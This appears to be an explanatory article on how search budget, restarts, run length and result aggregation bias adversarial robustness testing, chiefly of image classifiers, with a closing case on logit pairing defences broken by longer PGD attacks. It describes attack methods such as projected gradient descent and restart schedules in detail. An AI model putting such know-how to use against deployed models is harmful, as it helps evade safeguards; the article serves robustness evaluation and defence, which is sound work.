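# How search budget, restarts and search heuristics bias the results of automated model testing

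## What a search for failures can and cannot show

A search-based test of an AI model uses an optimiser or a sampler to look for inputs on which the model fails. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label on a very slightly altered picture. Testers of language models now use it to look for prompts that draw out harmful replies. In both fields the tester takes a set of cases, has a program search for a failure on each, and reports how many cases produced none. If nearly all produced none, the tester calls the model robust. That verdict depends on the model, but also on how many times the program searched, how long each search lasted, where it began and what quantity the program tried to maximise.

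Random testing, the obvious alternative to search, finds common failures but is nearly useless for rare ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would find a failure with probability $1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, just under 0.1%. A tester who found none could not tell this system from one that never fails, and a 95% chance of finding a failure would require about three billion tests. A search can do much better because these failures, though rare, are easy to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, notes that the small changes that break image classifiers take relatively little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

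### What the search is looking for

A test needs a threat model, which states what the imagined attacker wants, may change and knows. In a common threat model for image classifiers, the attacker wants any wrong label, may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (papers write this limit as $\varepsilon = 8/255$), and knows everything about the model, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, the claim is trivially false if the attacker may change anything, because the attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

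An adversarial example is an input that stays within the limit and that the model gets wrong. The rest of the vocabulary describes the hunt for one:

- An item is one test case that the search tries to turn into a failure, such as a photograph or a harmful request.
- A run is one search on one item from one starting point, until it succeeds or stops. Its chance of finding a failure is the hit probability.
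- A restart is a further run on the same item from a new starting point, usually a random one. Many papers write "10 restarts" for ten runs in total, so "one restart" in such a paper means a single run.
- The search budget is the total effort that the tester allows per item, counted in steps, model calls, attempts or compute.

For an item $x$ with correct label $y$, let $S(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the threat model allows, and let the loss $L$ measure how wrong the model's answer $f(x')$ is. The quantity that the tester would like to know is the worst-case loss, averaged over items:

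$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use this expression to describe both attack and defence. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, one minus the expression is the true robust accuracy, which is the share of items that the model classifies correctly in every allowed version.

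Without the maximum, what remains is ordinary test error, which a tester can estimate well from a few hundred or a few thousand sampled images. The maximum is harder to estimate. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 colour values. A limit of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each value, so a single picture has something like $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. Nobody can try them all, so the tester has to search.

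### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual way to search for failures in image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, moves uphill on the loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) sets out the algorithm line by line, essentially as follows.

1. **Random start.** The program picks a random point in the allowed region. With a limit of 8, a colour value of 100 may start anywhere from 92 to 108.
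2. **Gradient step.** The program computes the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction of change that would raise the loss. In the common version it then moves every value by the same small amount in that direction.
3. **Projection.** The step may have carried some values over the limit, and the program moves these back to the nearest allowed point. A value of 107 that steps up by 2 lands on 109 and returns to 108.
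4. **Stopping rule.** If the model now gives a wrong label, the run has succeeded and can end. Otherwise the program goes back to the gradient step, until it has used up its fixed number of steps.

Steps 2 and 3 together make one line of mathematics, with $\alpha$ for the step size:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla \hat{L}\big(f(x^{(k)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

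The hat on $\hat{L}$ marks it as a surrogate objective, a smooth function that the program maximizes in place of whether the label is right or wrong. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves the label as it was, so the gradient of the right-or-wrong objective is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. One possible surrogate is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one. After a run fails, the tester can restart from another random point, and the program keeps the most damaging input from all the runs.

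### Why a run can get stuck

A search program that only moves to higher-scoring points stops at a local optimum, a point that scores higher than everything near it but may not be the highest overall. Which local optimum it reaches depends on where it started.

Suppose an attacker can alter an item only by setting a number $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The surrogate objective is the wrong label's score minus the right label's, so the model fails wherever it exceeds zero. The objective rises from −1 at $\delta=-1$ to a sharp peak of +1 at $\delta=-0.8$, then drops back to −1 at $\delta=-0.6$. From there it climbs slowly to a broad peak of −0.2 at $\delta=0.5$, then declines. The failures lie between −0.9 and −0.7, a tenth of the range. A run with small steps that starts to the left of −0.6 climbs the sharp peak and finds them. A run that starts anywhere else climbs the broad peak and stops at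 −0.2, where the model is still correct. A run from a random start therefore has a 20% chance of finding a failure, twice that of a single random guess. A run from the unaltered item, at $\delta=0$, never finds one, however many steps it is allowed.

Real models vary in whether they look like this. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods would struggle to find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran 10,000 starts per image on a differently trained network, and for some images the search found a failure only from a good starting point. A tester therefore cannot assume that the losses will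 cluster tightly on a new network.

A search that many testers would call thorough can also miss an isolated peak. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a handwritten "eight" from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, on which PGD found no failure with 200 steps from each of ten random starts. An exact solver then found an allowed change that made the model classify the image as a "two". The failure was in a corner of the allowed region, and over much of that region the gradient did not point toward it.

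### What a hit proves and what a miss proves

One verified failure proves that the model fails on at least one allowed version of that test item, however crude or lucky the search was. Anyone can confirm it by running the model again on the same input and checking that the change to the item is within the limit. Confirmation takes more care with language models, because a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide whether a reply counts as harmful, and the proof depends on how reliable that judge is.

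A search that finds no failures does not prove that a model is robust, because robustness is a claim about every allowed input and the search tests only a tiny share of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works. Larger searches have broken several published defences.

Measured robust accuracy, the share of items that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, is an upper bound on the true figure, because every item the search broke is breakable and some of the items it failed to break may be too. Tests of language models usually report the attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of items on which the attack worked. If the judge correctly identifies successful attacks, ASR is a lower bound on the share of items that some allowed attack could break.

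An incomplete search always makes the model look better than it is, whereas sampling error can go either way and shrinks as the test set grows. A tester who adds ten thousand more images without searching harder on each will reduce the sampling error but not the error from the search. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the difference between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attacker, and points out that a good score alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

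A lower bound on true robust accuracy requires formal proof. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for one item, that no allowed change alters the label. The share of items that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust gives the lower bound. Brau and colleagues explain that complete verification is an NP-complete problem for common networks, so in practice the computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Faster verifiers use approximations and return "unknown" for many items that are in fact robust.

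Where researchers have computed both bounds, the gap between them varies widely. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports the exact value for some small digit classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of identical design, one given ordinary adversarial training (practice on attacked images) and the other given training meant to make proofs easier. The attack used was AutoAttack, a standard set of searches.

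| Network and allowed change | Proved (lower bound) | Exact | Under attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.4 on a 0–1 scale (Tjeng and colleagues) | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, trained for proofs (Melis and colleagues) | 35.84% | unknown | 36.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, adversarial training only (Melis and colleagues) | about 0% | unknown | 41.99% |

The digit classifier mislabelled 26.13% of the images before any attack. An attack could make it mislabel a further 22.85%, but PGD, a respectable attack, missed more than two-fifths of those. The earlier proof method had a larger error, overestimating how many images were vulnerable.

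For the last network in the table, the lower bound is nearly useless. The verifier could not determine whether the network was robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. This leaves its robustness unproven, but is not evidence that it is fragile. Its accuracy under attack is five points higher than its sibling's, but its true robust accuracy might be 41% or 10%, and these figures are consistent with either. Most models are in this position or a worse one, with an upper bound but no lower bound, so the gap between their measured and true robust accuracy is unknown. Mosbach and colleagues warn that the upper bound "might be arbitrarily loose".

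Carlini and colleagues note that proofs generally cover only the specific items in the test set and do not establish what happens around any other input.

### One success is enough

Since the target is the worst case for each item, an item counts as failed if any run finds a failure on it. *ME-Net* (2019) states this rule for an attack with $n$ restarts, where the classifier succeeds on an image only if none of the $n$ attempts fools it. Carlini and colleagues extend the rule to different kinds of attack, whose results the tester should combine for each item before averaging across items.

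Combining the results of several runs in the wrong order can change the measured accuracy a good deal. Suppose a tester runs a search twice on each of four images. The first run breaks images A and B, and the second breaks B and C. Each run leaves two of the four standing, so a tester who averages over runs, or who reports the stronger run, reports 50% robust accuracy. The correct figure is 25%, because only image D survived both runs. When an image counts as robust only if it survives every run, extra runs can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

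The rule needs a change for models whose output is partly random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) tests such a classifier, which can also reject inputs. Over enough runs, it is likely to reject even an unaltered image at least once. Counting "any failure in $n$ tries" would then blame the attack for failures caused by the model's own randomness, so the paper reports the probability of a correct prediction instead. A simple safeguard is to run the unaltered input as many times as the attacked one and compare the results.

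### Two things called "budget"

Papers use "budget" for both the size of the allowed change and the amount of searching. Carlini and colleagues write "perturbation budget" for the size limit $\varepsilon$. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses "attack budgets" for the same limit, although the term suggests an amount of searching. Gowal and colleagues compare attacks under the same "computational budget", which does mean the amount of searching. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) calculates this amount as the number of steps times the number of restarts times the number of passes through the network that each step requires.

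The size limit is part of the threat model, so changing it changes the true accuracy under attack. The interval-bound paper with the "eight" example also tested one digit classifier at several limits with an identical search. Measured accuracy under attack fell from 96.10% at a limit of 0.2 to 89.66% at 0.4. The true accuracy also fell, because it was proved to be at least 95.52% at 0.2 and could be no higher than the measured 89.66% at 0.4. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

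The search budget affects the estimate of a model's robustness but not the robustness itself. In the *ME-Net* experiments, extra restarts alone lowered the measured accuracy of the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 43.8% to 41.9%. A claim that a model is "robust at 8/255" is therefore incomplete without the number of steps and runs used in the search. A small search budget is also hard to defend as a realistic limit on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which someone can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The plausible exception is an attacker who can reach the model only through a service that caps the number of queries. The cap is then part of the threat model, and the tester should state it as such.

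## Choosing the number of restarts and the length of each run

Once the threat model defines what the attacker may change, the tester must decide how many runs to make on each item and how long each run should last. Both use the same search budget, so more runs usually mean shorter runs. The best split depends on how often runs succeed and how early in a run success comes, and both vary from item to item.

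### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose that one run on a given item has hit probability $p$, and that the tester draws each starting point independently at random. A run misses with probability $1-p$. Independent probabilities multiply, so all of $R$ runs miss with probability $(1-p)^R$, and

$$P(\text{at least one hit in } R \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p)^R$$

For a 95% chance of a hit, the tester needs $(1-p)^R \le 0.05$, which means

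$$R \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p} \quad \text{for small } p$$

An item with a hit probability of 0.2 needs 14 runs, one with 0.01 needs 299, and one with 0.001 needs 2,995.

The independence assumption matters because, if every run starts from the unaltered image and the model has no randomness of its own, PGD follows the same path each time. Then $p$ is either 0 or 1, and restarts add nothing.

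### What a string of misses rules out

Usually the tester has the opposite problem: $R$ runs found nothing, and the question is how large $p$ could still be. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $R$ misses in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/R} \approx \frac{3}{R}$$

| Runs without a hit | 95% upper limit on $p$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
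| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Twenty runs per item is more than many published tests use, but it can still miss a failure that one run in eight would find. The limit also applies to each item separately. If each of 1,000 items had a hit probability of 13.9% per run, 20 runs would find no failure on about 50 of them, and the tester would report 5% robust accuracy for a model whose true robust accuracy is zero.

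These calculations concern the hit probability of one search, with its own step size, surrogate objective and way of choosing starting points. They do not show that no failure exists. In the earlier example with a single number $\delta$, a million runs from the unaltered item would bring the upper limit on the hit probability down to 0.0003% without reaching the sharp peak.

### Why a flat curve can mislead

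The formula applies to one item at a time, and the items in a test set differ. Take 1,000 items. The model cannot fail on 500 of them. Of the others, 200 have a hit probability of 0.5, 200 have 0.02 and 100 have 0.0005. The true failure rate is therefore 50%. The expected number of failures after $R$ runs per item is

$$200\,(1-0.5^R) + 200\,(1-0.98^R) + 100\,(1-0.9995^R)$$

| Runs per item | Found at $p=0.5$ (of 200) | Found at $p=0.02$ (of 200) | Found at $p=0.0005$ (of 100) | Failure rate found |
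|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | under 1 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 200 | 37 | under 1 | 23.7% |
| 100 | 200 | 173 | 5 | 37.8% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 39 | 43.9% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 99 | 49.9% |

A common check is to double the search and see whether the result changes. Here, going from 200 runs to 400 raises the failure rate by 1.2 points, from 40.6% to 41.8%. The search is still more than eight points short, though many testers would call it converged. It has nearly used up the items at 0.02 but has found only 18 of the 100 hardest. The curve flattens because the search uses up one group of items before it starts to break the next. A tenfold increase is a better check. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 adds six points. Even so, no curve, fitted or drawn by eye, can reveal a group of items that the search has not begun to break.

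Putting the average hit probability into the formula gives an error in the other direction. The average over these 1,000 items is 10.4%, so the formula gives $1-(1-0.104)^{10}$, or 67%, but ten runs break 23.7% of the items. The estimate is too high because most of the extra runs go to items that the search has already broken or will never break.

The items on which the model cannot fail also account for most of the runs. If the tester allows up to 1,000 runs per item and stops at the first failure, the total is about 589,000 runs, of which 500,000 are spent on these items. The tester can't skip them because, after a few hundred runs without a failure, they look the same as items with a hit probability of 0.0005.

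### Dividing a fixed number of steps

So far the length of a run has been fixed. Now suppose the tester has a budget of 1,000 steps for one item, and that a run succeeds within 10 steps with probability 0.001, within 100 steps with probability 0.10, and within 1,000 steps with probability 0.15.

| Division of 1,000 steps | Hit probability of one run | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of 10 steps | 0.001 | 9.5% |
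| 10 runs of 100 steps | 0.10 | 65% |
| 1 run of 1,000 steps | 0.15 | 15% |

Runs of ten steps are too short to make progress. A single long run spends nine-tenths of its budget on a path that is probably stuck, which raises the hit probability by only five percentage points. For the same item and total budget, the hit rate can be 10% or 65% depending on how the budget is divided between restarts and run length, a setting that many papers mention only briefly.

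Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give the general formula. They study AI agents that attempt software tasks, where a hit is a solved task, but the arithmetic is the same. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a run succeeds within $t$ steps. A budget of $B$ steps with a cutoff of $c$ pays for $q=\lfloor B/c \rfloor$ full runs and leaves $r$ steps for a last, shorter one, so the chance of success is

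$$P_c(B) = 1-\big(1-F(c)\big)^q\big(1-F(r)\big)$$

With a budget of 1,000 and a cutoff of 300, for example, the tester makes three runs of 300 steps and one of 100.

No cutoff is best for every item, as two extreme cases show. With a budget of 1,000 steps, a tester can do ten runs of 100 steps or one run of 1,000. If an item always fails at step 101, only the long run finds the failure. If an item instead fails at step 100 in 10% of runs and never fails in the rest, the ten short runs have a 65% chance of finding the failure and the long run has a 10% chance. A tester who sees no failure in the first 100 steps of a run cannot tell which kind of item it is.

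The best length for each run depends on the hazard, which is the chance that a run succeeds on its next step given that it has not succeeded yet. Restarting is better when the hazard is falling, and continuing is better when it is rising. If the hazard is constant, it makes no difference how the budget is split between runs. In the 1,000-step example, the hazard averages about 1 in 10,000 per step over the first ten steps, about 1 in 900 over the next ninety, and about 1 in 16,000 after that, which is why a cutoff near 100 works so well.

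In practice, restarts can help or hurt. In Jain and Vedam's experiments, restarting an agent after 16 of its 30 permitted model calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points and lowered another's by 42.29 points. The gain came from one failed attempt on one task and did not recur on new tasks. When each run takes this many model calls, a tester rarely has enough runs to estimate the hazard.

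### Restart schedules with a guarantee

Computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone attacked neural networks. Some randomised algorithms, called Las Vegas algorithms, always give a right answer but take an unpredictable time, and a lucky run may finish thousands of times sooner than an unlucky one. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) worked out how to restart such an algorithm to minimise the expected total time to the first success in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*.

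When the tester knows the distribution of run times, the best schedule is to use one fixed cutoff every time. If $T$ is the number of steps that a run would need, a run with cutoff $c$ costs $\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)]$ steps on average, and it takes $1/F(c)$ runs on average to get a success. The expected total is

$$\ell(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)]}{F(c)}$$

and the best cutoff is the one that makes this smallest. (It may be infinite, in which case the best policy is never to restart.) In the example above, the expected total is about 10,000 steps with a cutoff of 10, at most 1,000 with a cutoff of 100, and about 6,000 with a cutoff of 1,000. No schedule that mixes different lengths can beat the best fixed cutoff on expected time.

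When the distribution is unknown, they propose runs of lengths

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

in some chosen unit of steps. The rule is that after every two runs of a given length, the tester makes one of twice that length. Over time the schedule spends about equal effort at every length, so no length is badly neglected. If the best fixed cutoff would take $\ell^*$ steps on average, this sequence takes at most a constant times $\ell^* \log \ell^*$, whatever the distribution, and no other schedule chosen in ignorance can improve on that by more than a constant factor. A simpler schedule with a similar guarantee draws the length $t$ of each run at random, with probability proportional to $1/t^2$.

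This remarkable result is less useful for testing a model than it may seem, because it concerns the average time to a success when the search has no time limit. A test stops at a fixed budget, and a search on an item that never fails cannot succeed. Jain and Vedam point out that for any finite schedule whose longest run is shorter than the budget, there are items on which every run stops too soon but a single uninterrupted run could succeed.

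The order of the run lengths is universal, but someone still has to guess the unit, and that choice matters a great deal within a fixed budget. In the earlier 1,000-step example, suppose that nearly all the successes in the first 100 steps come just before step 100. With a unit of 10 steps, the budget allows 44 runs, but only one, of 160 steps, is long enough to be useful, and the chance of a hit is between 14% and 19%. With a unit of 100 steps, the budget allows four runs of 100 steps and three of 200, and the chance is at least 52%. Ten runs of 100 steps would have given 65%.

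The constant factor can slow a search even without a fixed budget. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) compared restart schedules on a randomised solver for logic puzzles, using 100 sampled run times per puzzle. A fixed cutoff, calculated separately for each puzzle, was on average 2.7 times as fast as Luby's sequence but only 1.06 times as fast as never restarting. Luby's sequence was therefore probably slower than never restarting on these puzzles.

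A pilot is usually the better choice for a model test. The tester makes some long runs on a sample of items and records the step at which each run succeeds. A run that succeeded at step 40 would have succeeded under any cutoff of 40 or more, so one set of long runs gives an estimate of $F(c)$ for every shorter cutoff. This does not work for attacks that reduce their step size on a schedule set by the run length. Most of the successes in a small pilot also come from easy items, so a cutoff tuned to them may stop runs on hard items too soon. This is a reason to keep a few long runs in the main test.

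### What extra steps and extra runs have done in practice

An attack can seem to have converged when more steps barely lower accuracy, even though more restarts would lower it further. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then tuned it on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack from a single start. When Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, attacked the network with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

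Mosbach and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, so the last figure has a sampling error of about three points either way. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 4.3 points, but the true effect of the extra search could be nearer one point or nearer seven. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their network still beat ordinary adversarial training, which scored 45.8%, by 7.1 points. But the 45.8% came from the weaker attack, and a search with 1,000 starts might well have lowered it too. Other networks have been far more sensitive to restarts, including some that Mosbach and colleagues attacked from 10,000 starts per image.

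For some networks, longer runs and more restarts barely change the measured accuracy. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a variant of adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was 53.92% with one run of 100 steps, 53.87% with one run of 1,000 steps, and 53.92% with ten runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 31.28%, 31.24% and 31.11%. The paper's own defence was just as stable, and the paper presents this as a sign that the defence does not cause gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although the failures remain.

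The flat result is good evidence that no large group of images has a middling hit probability. If 5% of the images had a hit probability of 0.02, nine extra runs would have lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by nowhere near that much. The result is weak evidence about rare hits, because even if a tenth of all the images had a hit probability of 0.0005, nine extra runs would lower accuracy by less than 0.05 points. The drop in the pre-trained network appeared only after a hundred times as many runs.

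In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) varied both the number of restarts and the length of each run on three ImageNet classifiers: an ordinary deep network, one with layers meant to remove noise, and their own, which looks at the image 16 times in succession. The attack had to make the model give a particular wrong label, chosen at random, within a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their figures let us compare more restarts with longer runs for the same amount of computation.

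| Total steps | Division | Ordinary | Noise-removing | Successive glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 runs of 100 | 39.37% | 44.68% | 47.27% |
| 1,000 | 1 run of 1,000 | 37.41% | 43.57% | 46.74% |
| 10,000 | 100 runs of 100 | 39.15% | 44.68% | 47.09% |
| 10,000 | 10 runs of 1,000 | 36.51% | 41.91% | 46.09% |

Longer runs lowered accuracy more than shorter ones in every comparison. Increasing the number of short runs from 10 to 100 lowered it almost no further, while ten long runs lowered it more than one did. A single run of 10,000 steps gave accuracies of 36.78%, 42.99% and 46.20%, which was no better than ten runs of 1,000 steps. The single run used a different sample of images, so differences of a percentage point mean little.

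Run length could also change which network looked best. Under a 10-step attack, a lower-compute version of the network with successive glances scored 57.45% and the noise-removing network scored 56.33%. At 1,000 steps the order reversed, with scores of 38.70% and 43.39%, so a tester who used only the short attack would have chosen the wrong model.

Long runs did so well here partly because the steps were small. In all but the 10-step attack, Zoran and colleagues changed each colour value by 1/255 at a time, so crossing the allowed region from one side to the other took 32 steps, before any finer searching. Smaller steps would make the crossing take longer, so whether 100 steps is a long run depends on the step size.

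### Stopping a run that cannot succeed

It is sometimes possible to tell that a run is stuck. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed that PGD often ends up alternating between the same few points. Suppose one colour value has reached its upper limit of 108. Each step pushes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Meanwhile, a second value moves from 104 to 106, where the gradient changes sign, so the next step returns it to 104. The run is now alternating between two images, both of which the model classifies correctly.

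If the step size is fixed and the search has no random element, the next point depends only on the current one. If the program returns to a point it has already visited, it will therefore repeat the same loop until the budget runs out. None of the points in the loop is a failure, so the program can stop the run at once without losing anything. To detect a repeat, it stores a short numerical fingerprint of every point and compares each new fingerprint with the stored ones.

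Doldo and colleagues tested the rule on 12 published networks with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Measured accuracy was identical with and without it. The rule cut the total number of steps by about 90% or more on eight of the networks, and by as much as 96%. For one CIFAR-100 network, the total fell from 4.8 million steps to 184,000. The reduction was a little under half on two other networks. It was less than 2% on the last two, because their runs almost never fell into a loop.

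Stopping at the first success saves time. Successful attacks typically took two or three steps, but three widely used attack libraries continued to the last step. A program that checks only the final point can also miss a failure that occurred earlier in the run.

Once a run enters a loop, more steps from the same start won't help. Another start may still succeed, so the obvious use for the saved steps is more restarts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on seven CIFAR networks, jumping to a new random start after each loop until they had used 500 steps. Accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, and on two networks it did not fall. They concluded that restarts offer only marginal improvements. But even on the networks where loops formed fastest, after about 35 steps, 500 steps allow only about 14 runs. If all 14 fail on an item, the upper limit on the chance that a single run succeeds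 is still 19%, so the result doesn't show what a thousand runs would find.

The rule does not apply to every search. An attack can revisit a point and leave it by a different route if it uses momentum, where each step depends partly on earlier ones, or if the model under attack adds random noise to its own calculations.

### Averaging over runs

Some testers report the average success rate of a run instead of counting an item as failed if any run breaks it. If $p$ is the probability that a single run breaks a given item, the average success rate estimates the mean of $p$ over the items, which is the relevant measure when the attacker gets only one try. The share of items broken by at least one of $R$ runs estimates the mean of $1-(1-p)^R$.

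In the example with 1,000 items, the average is 10.4% however many runs the tester makes. Ten thousand runs per item would estimate that average very precisely, while the worst-case figure from the same runs would be 49.9%. More runs make the average more precise, but it still doesn't measure the worst case.

Averages can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that on one model, each run has a 10% chance of finding a failure on any item, and that on another, every run finds a failure on a fifth of the items and no run does on the rest. The average success rates are 10% and 20%, so the first model looks safer. But the worst-case rates are 27% and 20% with three runs per item, and over 99% and 20% with 50 runs.

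Adding restarts did not change the ranking of models in one published comparison. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, compared image models with two designs of attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input. Their main results averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over several runs. When they repeated the PGD attacks with three random starts per image, ASR rose throughout, and the newer design was still at least as vulnerable as the older one. This supports their ranking more strongly than the averages alone, though three starts are few, and the averaged rates understate how many images an attacker could break with repeated attempts.

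Software can also introduce a smaller error when it combines the results of several runs. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a library of attacks, shows how to score several PGD runs together and how to keep, for each image, the altered version with the highest loss. That version is not always a failure, even when another run found one. Suppose one run ends with the model giving the right label a probability of 0.40 and a wrong label 0.45, which is a failure. A second run ends with the right label at 0.35 and no other label above 0.30, which is not a failure. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the right label, so it is higher for the second version, and a program that keeps the highest loss discards the failure. Checking every run's output for a wrong label avoids this.

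## How small searches made the logit pairing defences look strong

A thousand restarts lowered the accuracy of the pre-trained network in the last section by about four points. Larger searches lowered accuracy far more for logit pairing, a family of defences from 2018. One of these defences scored 70.6% under a standard attack and 5.0% under a stronger one. The paper that broke them reports results at several attack settings, so we can see how much of the error came from weak runs and how much from too few runs.

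### What the defences train a model to do

An image classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three training penalties that act on the logits.

Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between a model's scores for an image and its scores for an attacked copy of that image. If a picture of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the attacked copy scores 5 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", training pushes the two sets of scores together. Ordinary adversarial training only pushes the model to label the attacked copy "cat". Kannan and colleagues argued that this leaves out the useful information that the copy closely resembles one particular picture.

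Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two unaltered images picked at random, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it to see what the penalty did without attacked images, and were surprised by how robust the resulting models seemed. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, which would make the model less overconfident. To test this, they tried logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly.

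For $n$ pairs of images, both pairing methods minimise

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(z(x_i),\,z(x_i')\big)$$

where $J$ is the usual training loss, $z(x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$, $D$ measures the distance between two lists, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The partner $x_i'$ is the attacked copy in adversarial logit pairing and another image in clean logit pairing. Logit squeezing replaces $D$ with the size of $z(x_i)$. Small scores don't make a model robust by themselves, since halving every score reduces the penalty without changing a single label.

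Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which use only unaltered images, were attractive because they require almost no more computation than ordinary training. Adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training, and on ImageNet it took 53 machines about six days.

### What Kannan and colleagues claimed

Kannan and colleagues reported 96.4% accuracy under attack on MNIST digits for adversarial logit pairing, 93.2% for adversarial training and 86.4% for logit squeezing. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper's main result was on ImageNet, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 and had to produce a particular wrong label. Adversarial logit pairing scored 27.9% there, against 3.9% for adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

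The searches behind these figures were small. The MNIST attack made one run of 40 steps of size 2.55, the settings Mądry and colleagues had used. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack and reported the worst result. But no attack took more than ten steps, and the multi-step attacks moved a colour value by at most 2 per step. Ten such steps move a value by at most 20, while the allowed range can be 32 wide, so a value that started near one edge could not reach the other. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to the measured figure, and that others might develop attacks against their work.

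### The re-test on ImageNet

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They started from the released test code and found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped improving.

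Under this attack the model gave the right label for only 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen label for 98.6%. When any wrong label would do, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues also tracked the loss at each step. The attack generally needed more steps on the defended model than on an ordinary one, but at a perturbation limit of 16 both ended with roughly 0% accuracy. The defence had slowed the search, so the model looked robust in a test with few steps.

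Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% was indeed for a different design, Inception V3, while the code page for the re-test, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, describes a ResNet-v2-50 that takes images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The re-test therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but does not strictly refute the 27.9%. That figure is still an upper bound from runs of at most ten steps, on models that outsiders could not check.

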